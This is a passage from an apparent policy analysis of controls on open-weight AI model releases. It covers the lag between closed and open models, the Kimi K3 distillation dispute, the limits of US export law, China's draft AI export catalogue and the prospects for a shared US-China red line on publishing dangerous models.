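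The gap also depends on the task. Kimi K3 came out five weeks after Claude Fable 5 and beat it on a major coding leaderboard. But that same month, Kimi K3 scored less than half the average of the top American models at exploiting software flaws. In August, GLM-5.3 scored higher than leading American models on a test of finding known flaws. Restricting the ability to find flaws might therefore barely delay its spread, while restricting the ability to exploit them might delay it by several months.

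These estimates start from the closed model's release, but its developer usually has the model before then. Defenders could start work earlier if the developer told them what was coming, as Anthropic did with its partners in Project Glasswing.

If leading closed developers slowed down while open-model developers kept going, defenders would have less warning before open models caught up. A four-month gap between closed and open models would shrink to about two and a half months if every leading closed developer delayed its next model by six weeks, as Anthropic did. However, open-model developers would slow down too if they relied on copying the closed models.

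### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. It soon faced a disputed accusation that it had distilled the model from Claude Fable. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* refers more cautiously to speculation that Moonshot had used American companies' intellectual property. After that speculation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property and possible sanctions.

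The dates make it unlikely that most of K3's ability came from Fable. Anthropic launched Fable on 9 June, withdrew it on 12 June and restored access on 1 July, so outsiders could use it for less than three weeks before K3 appeared. Training a model of K3's size almost certainly takes longer. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, or distilled older American models that had been available for months.

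If distillation explains much of how quickly rivals catch up, closed developers could lengthen their lead by controlling who uses their models. But it is hard to know who a customer really is. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as likely to have ties to China's army, but export law did not stop the subsidiaries from buying the services. Google said its terms forbid distillation, and OpenAI suspended users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation.

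Safeguards can also limit what a rival learns. If a hosted model refuses to write exploits, its customers can't collect exploits from it to train on. Kimi K3 is strong at programming but weak at exploitation, which could be because it learned from guarded models or because Moonshot used little attack material in training. The dispute can't be settled from its scores, since they fit both explanations.

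### What a delay of four months is worth

Some defences can be put in place within four months, but others need much longer. The table uses the pace of earlier efforts as a rough guide.

| Defence | How long it took | Possible in four months? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies patch their own code with Claude Security | More than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks | Yes |
| Popular websites install the Heartbleed patch | About 3 percent still vulnerable after two months | Mostly |
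| Open-source projects patch the flaws Anthropic has reported | Nearly four years for the current backlog, at the pace of May to November 2026 | No |
| Scientists and regulators deliver a first COVID-19 vaccine | About 11 months after publication of the genome | No |
| Governments vaccinate half the world | About two years | No |

The estimate for open-source projects comes from Anthropic's figures. Maintainers patched 532 of the reported flaws between 22 May and 2 November, or about 3.2 a day. At that rate they would patch about 400 of the 4,458 in the backlog in four months. More money and better tools could speed up patching, and maintainers could start with the most dangerous flaws, but new reports would keep arriving.

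A short delay is most useful against cyberattacks if the developer uses it to help defenders, as Z.ai did when it warned organisations about their vulnerabilities before publishing GLM-5.3. If a company keeps its model private and tells nobody what the model can do, most of those vulnerabilities will still be there when a rival publishes its own model.

A four-month delay is too short to prepare a vaccine against a biological attack, but it still postpones the danger. Suppose that publishing a model would add a 1 percent chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. Waiting four months would avoid about 3,300 expected deaths, even if nobody used the time to prepare. "Someone else will publish it anyway" is therefore a weaker excuse for a developer that is well ahead than for one whose rivals will publish next week.

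### Why export law misses published weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Just Security notes that it covered only closed models. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since nobody would need to steal them. This exemption would have covered more closed models as open models improved.

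The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, confirmed on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* in June 2026 that the Trump administration was not enforcing it. The order against Fable and Mythos that month was separate and applied to hosted access.

Even if officials revived the rule, a company could avoid it by publishing its weights. Closing that gap would require a law making developers get permission before first publication, and that law would face free speech objections under the US Constitution. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech but thinks any licensing system should include speech protections anyway.

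The United States had a similar dispute over encryption. In 1995, MIT Press printed the source code of the encryption program PGP as a book, because the export rules treated printed books differently from software. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that encryption source code counted as speech, though it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The comparison with AI is imperfect because people can read source code but not a model's weights.

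Even a valid American law would leave foreign developers free to publish. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the order against Fable and marketed it as a model that companies anywhere could download and run. According to Lawfare, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model the same week, built on Alibaba's Qwen. Neither developer had time to train a model in response to the order, but both gave people who had lost access to Fable an alternative.

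Just Security argues that controls on open models would be porous and would reduce American influence. It proposes instead assessing each model's risk and choosing a suitable form of release. This is close to a red zone and would face the same difficulty abroad, because a Chinese company does not have to accept an American assessment.

Khawam accepts that developers lose control once they publish the weights, but thinks export controls can still work at certain points in the supply chain. Governments have at least four places to apply them:

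- **Before publication.** A government can protect unpublished weights from theft and stop a domestic developer from releasing them.
- **Chips.** Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, and few companies can make them. Just Security expects controls on the equipment for making chips to keep imposing costs and delays, but not to decide who leads in AI.
- **Cloud services.** A government can regulate the companies that rent out hardware for very large models, as MacCarthy suggests.
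- **Hosted access.** Developers can watch for distillation and check who owns the companies that buy their services.

Chip controls slow every use of AI in the target country, so they are a blunt way to enforce a red zone. Cloud controls can be narrower, because a government can name the models that providers may not host. But cloud controls will not stop an attacker who owns enough hardware, and smaller models need much less.

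### China's draft catalogue

China supplies the leading open-weight models, so a Chinese restriction on releases could do more than an American one to keep dangerous weights off the internet. In July 2026, Ministry of Commerce officials were reportedly discussing export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai). Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* describes Beijing as moving to limit the spread of Chinese models abroad, while Washington moved to limit their entry into the US.

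On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, counts six that exporters could not send abroad at all and 17 that would need a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists them, and the entries closest to a red zone are:

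| Subject | Banned | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | AI that generates malicious code, adapts it to avoid detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, above set benchmarks |
| Training data | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data" |
| Agents | High-performance agents for highly sensitive settings | Agents that plan, use tools or work together, above set thresholds |
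| Large models | No separate ban | Weights, source code and architecture of models above a size or ranking threshold |

The cyber entries require a licence for finding flaws and ban building malware that can attack sensitive systems. That division falls roughly where the experiments on separating capabilities suggested one might be possible. A general coding model might both find flaws and build such malware, so officials would have to decide whether it counts as a tool for making malware.

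The ministries also proposed banning exports of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous. The ban, listed under biomedicine, would cover the laboratory techniques themselves, so it resembles Howard's suggestion of protecting what an attacker needs.

Reports differ on which large models would need a licence. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes models trained on important data that also have at least 2 trillion parameters or a place in the global top ten. ChinaTalk (2026), which spent three days on the draft, reads it differently. On its reading, a model needs a licence if it meets any one of three conditions:

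1. Its developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. It is at a "global leading" level, meaning the top ten in public evaluations.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal also treat the conditions as alternatives, and say that the exemptions for models trained on important data leave the other controls on large models in place. Akin lists the two kinds of model separately too. The newspaper account therefore seems to have merged two entries, and ChinaTalk's reading is better.

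The compute threshold of 10^26 operations would not yet cover any Chinese model. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. One of Alibaba's largest models has 2.4 trillion parameters but, judging by its name, uses only 95 billion for each token. By the formula C = 6ND (compute equals six times the parameters used per token times the number of training tokens), Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, eleven times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

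The threshold of 2 trillion parameters catches more models. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above it, including Kimi K3 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. None are from DeepSeek or Z.ai, so Z.ai's GLM-5.3 would fall below the threshold despite its cyber ability. A developer could also design a model to stay just under it.

The ranking condition is the broadest. A model can meet it through overall performance, usage, training efficiency or safety, so a model could need a licence because it ranked among the ten safest in the world. That makes sense if the aim is to protect valuable technology, but little sense as a test of danger. ChinaTalk classes the controls on frontier models as mainly about intellectual property and those on cyber tools as mainly about state security.

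### Open releases get the easier treatment

Whether a Chinese company needs a licence would depend on how it delivers the model as well as on the model itself. For a model that meets the thresholds, the ministries propose:

| How people abroad get the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through a website, app or API | No export licence |
| As a lightweight version on their own device | No export licence |
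| From servers abroad that the Chinese company owns | Licence, which may be automatic |
| As weights delivered privately to a customer | Licence |
| Through a new open release | Licence, which may be automatic |
| As weights that are already public | No export licence |

Under China's proposed export controls, a company might face a full review for giving model weights to one bank in Singapore but get automatic approval for publishing them to everyone. If the danger is misuse, publication should get the stricter review, because a bank can promise to guard its copy and the public can't. The proposed rules do fit a policy of spreading Chinese technology while keeping track of private deals. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports the ministry's explanation that automatic licensing would support open-source AI and let exports proceed upon registration.

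The automatic licence would apply only to technologies on the restricted list, so malware tools on the banned list could not get one. But according to Akin, the exemption for public technology covers every AI entry, including the banned ones. If someone had already published such a tool, other companies could apparently pass it on freely, so the ban would have to stop the first release.

China and the United States have also begun by targeting different activities. The American order of June restricted people's use of a hosted model, which the Chinese draft does not cover. The draft would instead require a license to deliver weights to foreign customers, which the United States no longer controls. Neither country has a working rule that stops a company from publishing the weights of a very capable model.

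The catalogue is not final. Public consultation ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December. But exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance since 16 October. Six days later, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered models for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration therefore doesn't seem to be slowing releases much.

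Publishing draft rules before enforcing them may speed up some releases. ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, because the controls would not cover weights that are already public.

### Alibaba and the countries that rely on Chinese weights

In November, Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba, by contrast, had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. They place this among several moves by Chinese companies after the export proposal, but Alibaba also had a commercial reason. It can charge for a hosted model, while customers who can download a model don't have to pay Alibaba to run it. The draft would add to that incentive, because hosted access needs no export licence.

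This matters to many people outside China. National Law Review reports that Qwen models had passed one billion downloads by mid-2026 and were the basis of about 40 percent of new modified models on Hugging Face. Copies people already have will keep working but will fall behind newer models, so a company that built its products on Qwen may have to choose between an ageing model and a service that Alibaba controls.

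*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the uncertainty for Indian businesses that use DeepSeek and Qwen. It cites Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who thinks the controls could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud companies. Colville also found it unclear what the promise of fast approval would mean in practice.

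Countries that turned to open weights to avoid depending on the United States may therefore now depend on China instead. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that Washington could switch off American models overnight. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that Chinese companies give away the weights and then sell the technology around them, as Huawei did with telecom networks. China can't switch off a model that has already been downloaded, but it can influence whether another is released.

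Other developers could fill the gap if Chinese companies stopped publishing. In March, Nvidia formed a coalition to build open frontier models with Mistral AI of France, Sarvam of India, Thinking Machines and others. That would help countries that need an alternative supplier, but a red zone agreed between the United States and China would then have to cover companies in France and India too.

### Whether the United States and China could share a line

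In September 2026, Axios reported that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Whether they could settle on a common line depends partly on what each would gain by breaking it.

Suppose that a country gets 3 units of benefit, in customers and influence, from publishing a dangerous model, or 1.5 if the other country publishes too. Once either has published, both suffer 5 units of harm. China's results would then be:

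| | United States withholds | United States publishes |
|---|---|---|
| China withholds | 0 | −5 |
| China publishes | −2 | −3.5 |

China does better by withholding if the United States withholds, but by publishing if the United States publishes, because it will then suffer the harm whether or not it publishes. The same is true for the United States, so an agreement could last without penalties as long as each side trusted the other to keep it.

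If the harm were only 2 units, the United States and China would each do better by publishing, regardless of what the other did. But both would end up worse off than if neither had published, so an agreement to withhold would need penalties.

An engineered virus would spread to both countries, so biology probably resembles the example with 5 units of harm. Cyberattacks are a less clear case, because a government may expect its rivals to suffer more of them. Charles Li of TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees cyber capabilities as strategic assets. But a government with that view also has a reason not to publish its best models. So the two countries could agree not to publish such models even if both kept building them for their own use.

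A ban on publishing would also be easier to check than a ban on building. If a company publishes forbidden weights, anyone can download and test them, while an army can train a model in secret. But tests done after release would come too late to recover the copies. The countries would need to test models before release, so they would need some access to each other's unpublished models.

Officials in both countries have reasons to talk about this. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints the Chinese commerce ministry's answers about the catalogue. The ministry warned that non-state actors could use AI attack tools to threaten common security, and called for international cooperation on the spread of AI technology and loss of control. It also promised easier exports to fellow members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Those exports could weaken a common line if they included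 controlled models.

Choosing a threshold would be harder. The figure of 10^26 operations could serve as a compromise because it already appears in the Chinese draft, California's and New York's laws, and the abandoned American export rule. But no released Chinese model had reached it by October, so China could accept it without giving up any current model, and it would not cover GLM-5.3. A capability threshold would be fairer, but the American cyber benchmarks are classified and the Chinese ranking condition has little to do with danger.

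Any agreed line might also need to move. The Chinese ministry plans to remove technologies from its catalogue once they are no longer advanced, and a shared line could likewise stop covering an ability once defenders have prepared for it. Preparing might take months for software but could take years for biology, and other countries that can train frontier models would have to hold back for just as long.

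A more modest agreement could start by requiring each government to tell the other before one of its companies published a model above an agreed level. Testers from both countries would get hosted access for a few weeks. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 show that testers can learn something useful in a week without the weights. The US government could begin by inviting Chinese developers into its voluntary testing programme, which excludes their open-weight models.
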